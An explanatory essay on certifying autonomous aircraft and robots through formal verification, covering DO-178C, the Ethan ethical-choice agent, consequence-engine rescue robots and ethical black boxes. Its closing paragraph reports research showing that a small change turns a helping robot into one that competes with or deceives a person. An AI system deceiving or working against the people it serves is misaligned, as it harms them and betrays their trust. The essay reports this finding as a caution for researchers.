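Manufacturers usually show that aircraft software is safe by following DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA that its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. It sets objectives for planning, writing and verifying software, and describes the evidence a company needs to show it has met them. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, explains how formal methods can supply some of that evidence, but companies can't use the supplement on its own. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, treats these documents as an acceptable way to comply with the airworthiness rules but not the only one, much as the EU treats its harmonised standards.

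Moy and Ledinot (2013) report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that verification can cost up to seven times more than other development work, which gives companies a good reason to look for alternatives to testing. To check a function that limits how far an aircraft's flaps extend, a tester might try a dozen inputs. An engineer using proof would instead state in logic that the output stays below 40 degrees for every permitted input, then give this statement and the code to a theorem prover. Airbus calls this method "unit proof" and has replaced some tests with it for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Unit proof takes less effort overall than testing, mainly because it makes the software easier to maintain.

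Testers normally have to show that their tests exercised all of the code. This makes no sense for a proof, which has no test cases, so DO-333 asks for four other things:

- Every requirement has a proof, and engineers have justified every assumption behind it, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- The requirements are complete, in that they specify an output for all input conditions.
- No output depends on an input that it should not depend on.
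- The program contains no code without a corresponding requirement. Engineers have to check this by review or by some other analysis that isn't formal.

*Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation of the draft, warns that some testing is always necessary, even with all four. It also requires any formal model to be a conservative representation of the software, meaning roughly that the model must not leave out bad behaviour the real software could show. Certifiers may also want evidence that the proof tool itself works. NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT* notes that formal tools have rarely been qualified in this way, and describes a simulated qualification of Java PathFinder, the model checker that the Liverpool researchers' tool extends.

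Moy and Ledinot note that formal methods can't find all missing requirements. They credit the previous version of the standard with an excellent record, because nobody had died from "faulty implementation of software requirements" since 1992. That record doesn't cover software that correctly carried out a bad requirement, which is the main danger with an ethical rule.

### Checking an aircraft against the Rules of the Air

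A company that builds a manned aircraft has to certify the machine but not the pilot, who has a licence. If software replaces the pilot, the company also has to show that the software makes acceptable decisions. In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, proposed to use the Rules of the Air for this, since pilots have to follow them anyway. The British rules run to about 15,000 words and are often ambiguous, so the team chose three that were fairly clear:

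- Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The team wrote each rule as a formula. For the head-on rule it is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{approaching} \rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\mathit{right}\big)$$

where **G** again means "always" and **B** means "the agent believes". The head-on rule and the left-turn rule conflict if another aircraft approaches near an aerodrome. In one version of the left-turn formula, the team added an exception for approaching aircraft that the quoted rule doesn't contain. The exception is sensible, but it means that the people who translated the law also decided which rule has priority.

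Webster and colleagues built two models of the aircraft's decision-making. The first was a simple model that reacts to each message in a fixed way, and a model checker verified each rule within milliseconds. The second was a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent with 44 plans, written in the Gwendolen language, and checking a rule took minutes or hours. Both models satisfied all three rules. The team then planted a typical programming error in the BDI agent, which made it start turning right to avoid a collision and then turn left to get back on course, and the model checker found the error.

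A good pilot sometimes breaks the head-on rule. If the other aircraft's left wing drops, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would take both aircraft to the same side. Pilots call this judgement airmanship. When the team gave the agent plans for reading the other pilot's intentions, the agent no longer satisfied the original formula. The team replaced that formula with three, for an intruder that intends to go right, one that intends to go left, and one whose intention is unknown, and the agent satisfied them all. Webster and colleagues see no real conflict with the law, because pilots are expected to interpret the rules. But the proof now depends on the agent's belief about what the other pilot intends, and it would still hold if the agent mistook a wing dropping in turbulence for the start of a turn.

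In a follow-up, Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, give 23 properties, based on the Rules of the Air and on interviews with experts about airmanship. Three separate requirements share one formula:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{intruder} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{emergencyAvoid}\big)$$

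The formula means that whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it will eventually switch to its emergency phase. It represents the duties to turn right, to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, and not to fly dangerously close to other aircraft. This translation works only if the route planner then steers the aircraft safely to the right. The team assumes that it does, and that the sensors are accurate. The formula sets no deadline, so an agent that switched to its emergency phase an hour later would satisfy it. Using a more detailed model of the surroundings, the team also verified a minimum separation of 500 feet, which relates much more directly to the safety of people in the other aircraft.

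### Ethan, for when the lawful plans run out

In 2013, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, extended Gwendolen into a language called Ethan. An Ethan agent starts with ordinary plans, which its designers have verified against the Rules of the Air and assume to be ethical. If none of them applies, or the agent has tried them all without success, it does the following:

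1. It sends its current goal to a separate route planner, with a list of the ethical concerns that matter in the current phase of flight.
2. The planner returns new plans and labels each with the concerns it risks violating.
3. The agent carries out the most ethical plan according to a fixed ranking of the concerns.
4. If the plan fails, the agent excludes it and chooses the best of the rest.

Ethan treats ethical concerns as soft constraints, which the agent may violate if it has no better plan. An earlier design for military robots, the ethical governor, vetoes unethical plans. A veto would not help an aircraft that is running out of fuel, because it has to come down somewhere even if every option is unethical.

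The concerns depend on the phase of flight. For example, moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground, but not when it is high in the air. The agent's designers supply the concerns and their ranks, and the agent never adds a concern or changes a rank.

To compare plans, give each concern a rank, with higher numbers for worse violations, and let $n_k(p)$ be the number of rank-$k$ concerns that plan $p$ violates. Then plan $p_1$ is more ethical than plan $p_2$ if

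$$\exists i\,\big(n_i(p_1) < n_i(p_2) \;\land\; \forall k > i:\; n_k(p_1) = n_k(p_2)\big)$$

The comparison starts at the worst rank and moves down until the plans differ in their number of violations. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is chosen. One violation at a high rank therefore counts for more than any number at lower ranks, much as one gold medal counts for more than any number of silvers in an Olympic medal table. If the plans have the same number of violations at every rank, they are equally ethical.

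Dennis and colleagues express this in two clauses. The clause for plans whose worst violations differ contains a misprint, because it compares the violations of $p_2$ with each other instead of with those of $p_1$. No plan could satisfy the clause as printed, since a concern can't outrank itself.

### Brake failure, low fuel and an erratic intruder

The team worked out three emergencies with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway, and a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. The runway has lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the right-hand side. The ranks are 1 for damaging the unmanned aircraft, 2 for hitting airport hardware, 3 for hitting people and 4 for hitting a manned aircraft.

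In another case, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The ranks are 1 for damaging the aircraft, 2 for breaking the rule against flying below 500 feet, 3 for hitting objects on the ground, 4 for damaging critical infrastructure and 5 for hitting people.

| Emergency | Plan | Ranks of the concerns violated |
|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | **Turn left off the runway** | 2, 1 |
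| | Turn right off the runway | 3, 1 |
| | Continue straight on | 4 |
| Low fuel | **Land on an empty public road** | 4, 2 |
| | Land in a field with overhead power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| | Land in a field with people | 5, 2 |

When the brakes fail, the agent turns left because the worst violation there has rank 2, compared with 3 on the right and 4 straight ahead. The number of violations matters only when the worst ones have equal rank, so the agent rejects going straight even though that violates only one concern. When fuel is low, the agent rules out the field with people because landing there involves a violation at rank 5. The road and the power-line field each have one violation at rank 4, but the power-line field also has one at rank 3 and the road has none, so the agent lands on the road.

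In the remaining emergency, an aircraft approaches head-on and keeps matching the unmanned aircraft's manoeuvres. The agent first turns right, as the law requires. When this fails, the planner offers a left turn (which violates a concern of rank 2), a return to base (rank 4) and an emergency landing (ranks 4, 3 and 2). The agent turns left and, when that also fails, returns to base.

Dennis and colleagues wrote the plans and their labels by hand for each example instead of using a real planner. The examples therefore demonstrate the choice between labelled plans, but they do not show that software could find and label such plans within seconds.

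The ranks also don't fully agree with the general policy in the same paper, which treats harm to people as most serious, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft, and damage to property. With failed brakes, damaging the aircraft is ranked as less serious than damaging the runway lights. There may be a good reason for this, since other pilots rely on the lights. The difference doesn't change the result here, because turning left risks both. But if one plan wrecked only the aircraft and another broke only a few lights, the brake-failure ranking would favor wrecking the aircraft, contrary to the general policy.

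### What the model checker proved

Dennis and colleagues reported proofs for the intruder case. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any time and let each plan succeed or fail, and then checked one property for each of the four concerns. The property for the concern about objects on the ground is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{concern}(\mathit{ground}) \rightarrow \mathbf{B}\,\mathit{others\_violate}(\mathit{ground}, \mathit{aircraft})\big)$$

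This means that the agent chooses a plan that risks hitting something on the ground only if every plan it hasn't tried yet carries a risk at least as bad, either of hitting something on the ground or of hitting another aircraft. The model checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property on a desktop computer. Dennis and colleagues call the work preliminary and leave open how well it would scale to larger agents.

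Dennis and colleagues conclude that the prototype acts unethically only if its other options are even less ethical. The four properties establish slightly less than that. Suppose a faulty agent, after the failed left turn, chose the emergency landing before the return to base. All four properties would still hold, because the return to base also has a violation at rank 4. But under the ordering, the return to base is clearly more ethical, because it violates nothing else. The properties therefore check only the worst violation, not how ties are broken. Dennis and colleagues mention that "further similar properties" can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan, and a certifier should ask for these as well.

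The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, followed in 2016. It claims that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs", a qualification that covers wrong labels and faulty sensors. The researchers also broadened the checks. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describes two methods besides the one from 2013:

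- Use anonymous plans and go through every combination of violated concerns. With four concerns there are 16 possible combinations for each plan, so three plans already give 4,096 cases.
- Fix the plans and their consequences, but vary which plans are available.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, use the second method's emergency landing to explain why the method is useful. Any combination of four landing sites may be available to the aircraft: an empty field, a public road, a field with power lines and a field with people. The model checker confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. In this version, the road and the power-line field violate the same single concern, damage to property, so the ordering treats them as equal. In 2013, the same ordering ranked the road above the power-line field. The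 difference comes entirely from the labels, and the more finely the designers divide the concerns, the more the number of violations can affect the result.

### A slight risk of a grave harm

Dennis and colleagues say they don't consider "to what degree a concern is violated, only that it is violated". Hitting one person counts as one violation, and so does hitting ten. Once the planner has applied a label, probability doesn't matter either.

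Suppose the aircraft that is low on fuel can land either in a large field, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a lone walker at the far end, or on the road, with a 90% chance of bringing down the power line to a nearby town. Ethan chooses the road, and would do so even if the chance of hitting the walker were one in a billion. Few people would want a human pilot to follow this policy, which over 100,000 such emergencies would save about one walker and cause about 90,000 power cuts. Some of those power cuts would probably kill people too, such as patients on ventilators at home, but the label "critical infrastructure" doesn't include those deaths.

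Stricter labelling makes the problem worse. Almost any emergency landing carries some tiny risk to people, so a stricter planner would attach the label "people" to every plan. A landing with a 50% chance of hitting a crowd would then tie at rank 5 with one that has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting anybody. Lesser concerns would decide between them, so the aircraft could choose the riskier landing to avoid damaging a fence. The planner therefore has to ignore risks below some threshold, and choosing that threshold is an ethical decision. In Ethan, the threshold would be part of the planner, which the proofs don't cover.

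The ordering does have advantages. It doesn't require probabilities. In an emergency there may be no time to estimate them, and the estimates could be badly wrong. A method that multiplied probability by harm would also have to value runway lights and human lives on the same scale. Regulators and the public can read a list of five ranked concerns and object to it, which is much harder with a table of weights.

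Designers could keep most of these advantages by splitting each concern into bands by probability. For example, they might give rank 5 to a chance of more than 1% of hitting people, rank 3 to a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1%, and rank 1 to any smaller chance. The ordering and its proof would stay the same, though somebody would still have to decide whether a small chance of killing a person is worse than certain damage to a power line. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes the question of how far to label concerns with severity and uncertainty as an open problem. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) lists later work that includes a method by Kolker and colleagues that takes uncertainty into account.

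The agent is also limited to one phase of flight at a time. If it has to avoid an intruder while landing, two rankings apply, and it may have no way to compare a concern from one with a concern from the other. Dennis and colleagues left this for future work. *Formal Raising* (2026) reports that Ghosh and Smith have since combined formal verification with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, for an unmanned aircraft in changing surroundings.

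### A ranking printed in reverse

The 2013 paper includes a program listing for the brake failure, and the listing gives the ranks in reverse:

| Concern | Rank in the text | Rank in the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging the unmanned aircraft itself | 1 | 4 |
| Hitting airport hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Hitting people | 3 | 2 |
| Hitting a manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

With the ranks in the listing, turning left violates concerns of rank 4 and 3, turning right violates 4 and 2, and going straight violates only rank 1. An agent that applied the published ordering to these ranks would drive straight at the manned aircraft. This is probably a mistake in preparing the listing, since the paper reports that the agent turned left, and the listing for the intruder case has its ranks in the correct order.

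The slip still helps show what a proof can find. If engineers loaded the reversed ranks into a real aircraft and used a model checker to verify that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan according to its policy, the check would pass. That result would be correct, because the agent would follow its policy perfectly, but it would not reveal that the ranks were reversed.

A model checker can catch the mistake if somebody writes down the correct order of the concerns separately. In the intruder case, the team typed the lists of equally bad or worse concerns into the properties by hand. If an engineer did this for the brake failure, using the ranks in the text, one property would require that the agent heads for the manned aircraft only if every other untried plan also risks hitting a manned aircraft. With the reversed ranks, the agent would violate this property, because turning left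 is untried and doesn't risk hitting a manned aircraft, and the model checker would report the error. But if the engineer generated the lists automatically from the faulty ranks, every property would pass.

Dennis and Fisher draw a similar distinction in their 2024 paper. Checking some properties verifies that the program implements its ethical theory correctly. Other properties describe a particular scenario and the right choice in it, and checking these is closer to validation. Dennis and Fisher argue that designers need both, even if the people affected have read and approved the rules. In their example, a smart home failed to evacuate its occupants during a fire because rules that had looked reasonable to its designers had an unexpected consequence. Checking scenarios would reveal such a fault before anyone was in danger.

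Scenario checks help only with mistakes that somebody would recognise. If everyone involved believed that an aircraft is worth more than a person beside the runway, they would write that belief into both the ranking and the expected answers, and the check would find no error.

### From lawful to ethical behaviour

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) consider how regulators could certify systems like these. They describe certification as a legal assessment more than a scientific one. Their framework divides an autonomous system into three layers and addresses the certification of each separately, so regulators don't need a single method for everything from motor control to moral choices.

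They introduce the subject with a history of what people have handed over to machines. At first, users of a tool controlled everything themselves, knew the rules for using it, and decided when to break them. Then people let machines such as autopilots control some of the operations. A self-driving car also has to follow the traffic rules, and a fully autonomous system would have to decide when to break them as well. The research on unmanned aircraft covers the same stages. Established methods cover the flight controls, Webster and colleagues checked compliance with the rules, and Ethan is an attempt to handle the decisions that remain when the rules don't help.

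The framework leaves regulators with a lot to do. Fisher and colleagues write that most standards barely address autonomy or uncertainty, and that it isn't possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools can check. This is too pessimistic about single rules, since Webster and colleagues translated several by hand, but it seems right for whole documents such as the 15,000-word Rules of the Air. Regulators could help by publishing a formal version of the clearer rules. Each manufacturer would then no longer have to decide, for example, whether "all possible measures" means more than switching to an emergency phase.

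Regulators also need to know why a system broke a rule. A car may speed because of a defect, such as a wrong speed limit in its data, or because it has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash, which may be good driving. With a BDI agent, investigators can look up the reason. But countries differ on whether a car may speed to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, when they wrote, did not permit drivers to exceed the speed limit even to save a life, because they might endanger somebody else. A car that worked like Ethan would therefore break German law in the cases it was designed for.

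Fisher and colleagues' framework does not address what makes a decision good, so no proof about Ethan covers the choice of concerns, their ranks or the point at which the agent may stop following the law. The agent looks for alternatives only when it has no lawful plans left, because its designers assume that a lawful plan is an ethical one. In the intruder case, it turns right first, even if the other aircraft's left wing has already dropped. The airmanship agent that Webster and colleagues built two years earlier would have turned left immediately.

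An aviation authority could settle some of this by publishing a ranking of concerns and the conditions under which an aircraft may depart from the Rules of the Air. It would need to consult pilots, as well as people who live near airports or walk in the fields where an aircraft might come down. Researchers working on care robots have developed more systematic ways to collect such rules from the people affected. With an official ranking, a proof like the one for Ethan would become useful evidence for certification, because a manufacturer could no longer pass by choosing a ranking that suited its aircraft.

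## A robot that stops people from walking into danger

In the aircraft examples, researchers specified by hand which ethical concerns each plan would violate. A robot that works among people has to predict such effects itself, because a move that is harmless now may hurt someone a few seconds later. Between 2014 and 2019, researchers in Bristol and Liverpool developed a design for a robot that simulates the results of its possible actions and steps in when someone is about to get hurt. They tested the design on small wheeled robots, rebuilt it for a model checker, and then used both physical tests and model checking on a humanoid.

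### From a veto to a rescue

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues developed the forerunner of this design, the ethical governor, for autonomous weapons. Dennis and Fisher describe it as a separate module that intercepted any command involving lethal force. It collected information about the situation in logical form and compared it with prohibitions and obligations from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the command broke a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled, the governor vetoed it. Otherwise it looked for the weapon and aim that would probably hit the target with the least collateral damage. Arkin's group assumed that the weapon could tell targets from other people, and supplied that information in its test scenarios. A later version for health care monitors people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. People with the disease often lose their facial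 expressions. If the governor detects raised voices, for example, it can intervene with a remark or a gesture.

A veto is no use when the harm comes from doing nothing. If a care-home resident is walking towards an open lift shaft while the robot stands still, there is no command to block. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, therefore gave a robot a "consequence engine", an internal simulator that models the robot, its surroundings and the people nearby. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates each possible action and scores the danger to everyone, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. In their example, a human is walking towards a hole:

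| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the human, so here it goes right and bumps into her. This resembles Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. Winfield and his co-authors don't suggest that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

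As Winfield explained on Robohub, the engine only blocks actions that have bad outcomes in the simulation; it doesn't control the robot. The robot makes the rescue because the engine has blocked every other action. This only works if the robot's ordinary controller has already generated the rescuing move as an option.

### One human in danger, then two

The 2014 experiments used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in a 220 by 180 cm arena. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in the tracking system's data. The robot with the consequence engine could detect it, but the robots standing in for humans could not. They drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles, so the robot with the engine could save one by getting in its way.

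Every half second the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds into the future. It assumed that a stand-in would keep its current speed and direction. This was slightly wrong, but the frequent simulations corrected the error as the robots came closer. The same assumption could be a nuisance with real people. For instance, the robot would bump into someone who walked up to a hole to look into it.

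When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot rescued it every time. The team then added a second stand-in, equally far from the hole, and ran the experiment 33 times. The robot saved one stand-in in 16 runs, both in three (9%) and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs. In some runs it tried to reach both at once and reached neither.

Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly earlier and the robot went there first. The team could have added a rule for choosing between the two dangers but decided that it should rest "on ethical rather than engineering grounds". This is a reasonable division of labour, but leaving the rule out affected the outcome, because even choosing at random would probably have saved somebody in most of the 14 runs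 in which the robot saved nobody.

### The same engine on a grid

The program on the wheeled robot didn't literally use the if-then rule. It added up weighted scores for the robot's progress towards its goal and the danger to everyone, then chose the move with the highest total. Such a program is hard to model check because positions and scores can take endlessly many values. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, therefore wrote a new version that works through a list of actors in order of priority, with humans first. If $A$ is the set of available actions and $d_h(a)$ is the total danger score for humans under action $a$, the first step keeps

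$$A_h = \{\,a \in A : d_h(a) \le d_h(a') \text{ for every } a' \in A\,\}$$

These are the actions least dangerous for humans. The second step selects the actions in $A_h$ that are least dangerous for the robot. From those, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

The robot's design includes two ethical choices that are easy to miss. First, the robot adds up the scores. With the 2014 values and a separate score for each person, bumping into three people would count as 12 and letting one person fall into the hole as 10, so the robot would let the person fall. The aircraft's ranking can't produce this result, because no number of lesser violations outweighs a graver one. Second, the last step breaks ties on grounds that aren't ethical. If the robot can save either of two people but not both, and is equally safe either way, it saves the one whose rescue takes it nearer to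 its destination.

The researchers tested the new version on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. On each turn, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and a human, and the robot would have fallen in on the way.

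The team then proved a narrower property, here in simplified notation:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{danger}(h) \land \mathbf{B}\,\mathit{path}(h)) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{fallen}(h)\big)$$

As before, **G** means "always" and **B** means "the robot believes". Whenever the robot believes that human *h* is in danger and that it has a safe path to *h*, it never comes to believe that *h* has fallen in. The property held for both humans, which is surprising because a robot should have to abandon one of them if both step towards the hole together. It held because the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, the nearest safe square to its goal. From there, whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked every safe path to the second one, so the property did not require the robot to save that human.

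A second model checker, which handles probabilities, calculated that the first human never falls and the second falls with probability 0.71875 (23/32). The second human's risk is high because the robot moves to the corner. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares.

They also verified the engine without a grid. The model checker gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot does. This makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 in total. The engine selected an action that ended with the human falling only when every other action did too. It selected one that ended with the robot falling only when each alternative ended with the robot falling, the human falling, or the human colliding with something.

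The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can't detect that a move will leave it with only bad options. It also can't make exceptions to its priorities, such as letting a robot come slightly too close to a person when that would save the robot from destruction.

### Asimov's laws on a humanoid

In 2019 the two groups moved the design to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues describe an ethical layer between the software that proposes tasks and the software that moves the robot. The layer chooses among the proposed tasks, but if all of them would leave the human too close to danger, its planner adds three points on the human's predicted path where the robot could intercept them.

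The team used Asimov's laws because they are simple and well known, not because it thought them a good moral code. It also added a fourth rule about practicalities. To decide between two tasks, the robot makes these comparisons in order and stops at the first that separates them:

1. Which task keeps the human further from danger?
2. Which task takes the robot closer to where a human has ordered it to go?
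3. Which task keeps the robot further from danger?
4. If the human is close to danger, which task involves less walking, since the robot might fall over? If the human is still far from danger, which task gives the robot more time to wait at the meeting point, in case its predictions are slightly wrong?

Exact ties in distance almost never happen, so a robot that applied the first comparison strictly would ignore any order to keep the human even one centimetre further from danger. The researchers therefore set thresholds. Tasks tie on danger if they keep the human (or, in the third comparison, the robot) at least 1.5 m from the dangerous object, and they tie on obedience if they bring the robot within 0.5 m of its ordered destination. For example, tasks that leave the human 1.6 m and 3 m from danger count as equally safe. If the distances are 1.2 m and 1.4 m, both are below the threshold,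 so the robot chooses the second task. Setting the thresholds is as much an ethical choice as a technical one, because a larger safety distance for the robot makes it more protective of itself.

The experiments took place in a 3 by 2.5 m arena containing a dangerous object and a safe one. A second NAO played the human. It walked at about 2 cm per second, half the rescuer's speed, and stopped if anything came within half a metre.

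| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Its own goal is the dangerous object | Went to the safe object instead |
| Obedience | The human orders it to the dangerous object | Went there |
| Rescue | The human walks towards the dangerous object | Blocked the human, then went to the safe object |
| Rescue despite an order | As above, but the human has ordered the robot to the dangerous object | Blocked the human first, then obeyed |
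| Rescue with the fourth rule | As in the first rescue, with danger thresholds of 1 m | Blocked the human further along the path |

The published results show one representative trial of each experiment. In the first two rescues, the robot misjudged the travel times and arrived from the side, but it revised its plan about once a second and still got there in time. In the last experiment, the fourth rule made it choose a meeting point with a longer wait, and it met the human directly on the path.

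The simulation assumes that the human doesn't know which objects are dangerous. That was true in these experiments, but in a care home the same robot might keep blocking a resident who knows the stove is hot and is going there to make tea.

### Two tasks, three tasks and five

Bremner and colleagues wrote the decision-making part of the layer as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program in Python, a language many roboticists use. A tool translated it automatically into a model for the model checker, which then tested one property for each of Asimov's laws. The first can be written as

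$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{current}(t_1) \rightarrow \neg\,(t_2 \prec_{\mathit{human}} t_1)\big)$$

where $t_2 \prec_{\mathit{human}} t_1$ means that task $t_2$ is better for the human's safety. The robot never carries out a task if the other one is safer for the human. The second property allows it to pick the less obedient task only for the sake of the human's safety, and the third allows it to pick the task that is riskier for itself only for the sake of safety or obedience. The paper prints the first formula with the two tasks swapped, which would forbid the robot to choose the safer one. The explanation next to the formula has them the right way round, but an auditor who read only the formula would be certifying the opposite of Asimov's first law.

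With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each check took less than a minute. With three tasks, the team gave up after a week. The model checker was trying every combination of comparison results, including impossible ones in which the first task beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. In such a circle no task is best, so the program selects none, and the model checker reported this as a failure.

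Real distances can't form such a circle. Once the researchers added the assumption that circles don't occur, the model checker verified all three properties, and also verified that the robot always eventually chooses a task. The model had about 1.7 million states, and checking each of the three laws took between 64 and 76 hours. The team supports the assumption with informal proofs and suggests a monitor that would report any violation while the robot is running.

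Bremner and colleagues consider a proof for three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. But in the rescue experiments the robot compared five: the three meeting points and the two objects. Nothing suggests that the program goes wrong with five tasks, and a proof by induction, like the one for the care-home delivery robot, could probably cover any number. A certifier should still ask for that proof, since the published one does not cover the choice the robot made in the laboratory.

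### Right reasons and bad results

Bremner and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world. "But we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons," they write. They mean that the robot picks the best option under its ethical rules, given the information it has. If it wrongly predicts that a woman will turn left, it may fail to save her even though it chose correctly.

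The two earlier studies allow a rough test of this claim, because both involved two humans and one hole:

| Result | Grid, calculated | Wheeled robots, 33 runs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human is safe | 100% | 58% |
| Both humans are safe | 28% | 9% |

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, which let the robot cross the whole arena in one turn. The simulated humans also behaved differently from the robots that played them. A regulator relying on the grid's figures would have expected the robot to save somebody every time. The proof about the engine in isolation doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns only the choice between predicted outcomes. The comparison therefore supports the claim that proofs about choices carry over to the physical world better than proofs about results.

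Even the proof about choices did not strictly apply to the wheeled robot, which ran the older program with weighted scores. Bremner and colleagues concluded from this work that it is hard to extract an accurate model from Python code entangled with the rest of a robot's software, so they kept the ethical reasoning separate and automated the translation.

The case of two humans also shows that "right reasons" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Suppose noise makes the first human look easier to save at one moment and the second human half a second later. The robot turns back and forth, every one of its choices is correct given its latest prediction, and both humans fall in. Few people would say that a lifeguard who did this had acted for the right reasons. Engineers could add a property that requires commitment:

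$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{rescue}(h) \rightarrow (\mathit{rescue}(h)\ \mathbf{W}\ (\mathit{safe}(h) \lor \mathit{lost}(h)))\big)$$

Once the robot has started to rescue *h*, it stops only when *h* is safe or beyond help. A model checker could verify this, but someone would still have to decide whom the robot should rescue first, and whether it may leave *h* to rescue a child who appears later.

### A flight recorder for ethical decisions

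After an accident, investigators need to find out whether the robot predicted wrongly or chose wrongly. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that all robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The NAO's ethical layer includes one, which logs the robots' positions, the tasks considered, the score of each task, the program's beliefs and the rule it applied, all with timestamps.

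Suppose the human in the rescue experiment had reached the dangerous object. If the log showed that the robot had predicted she would walk to the safe one, the fault was in its prediction. If the robot had predicted the danger correctly and still chose not to intercept her, the fault was in its choice of action. A verified program should never make that choice, so investigators would suspect that the robot was running different software from the version checked with the model checker. A proof therefore helps investigators use the log to narrow down the possible causes.

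*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a first draft of an open standard for such recorders. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot's behaviour. But the draft acknowledges that a robot would have to read its own recorder to answer the question "why did you just do that?", which conflicts with the one-way flow. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and recorders in cars as little as 30 seconds. The draft sets no minimum retention time, so a robot's records of an accident could be overwritten before a carer notices a bruise.

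The draft's field for the robot's decision and the reason for it is optional, as are the fields for sensors and movements. A manufacturer could therefore conform with a recorder that logs little more than the time, whereas the upper transparency levels of IEEE 7001 require the reasons. There is a good argument for making the camera and microphone fields optional, since few residents would want a permanent recording of their bedroom. Charisi and colleagues had already called for research on how to protect privacy and how much data the recorder needs. The case for recording the reasons is much stronger than the case for recording video, because reasons take up little space and usually reveal less about the resident.

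Researchers have built such recorders for the e-puck and for another robot, MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident with a robotic exoskeleton. The investigators compared witnesses' accounts with the recorder's data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it happening again. A recorder in one machine is less helpful when several autonomous systems contribute to an accident. For such accidents, *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a certified record that would also estimate how much each party contributed.

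### Turning a helper into a threat

Winfield also helped formulate one of the most serious objections to robots like these. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) programmed a NAO to help a person win a simple game. They showed that a very small change to the program made the robot compete with the person or deceive them. To help people, a robot has to predict what they will do and identify what is good for them, and it can use the same information to harm them.

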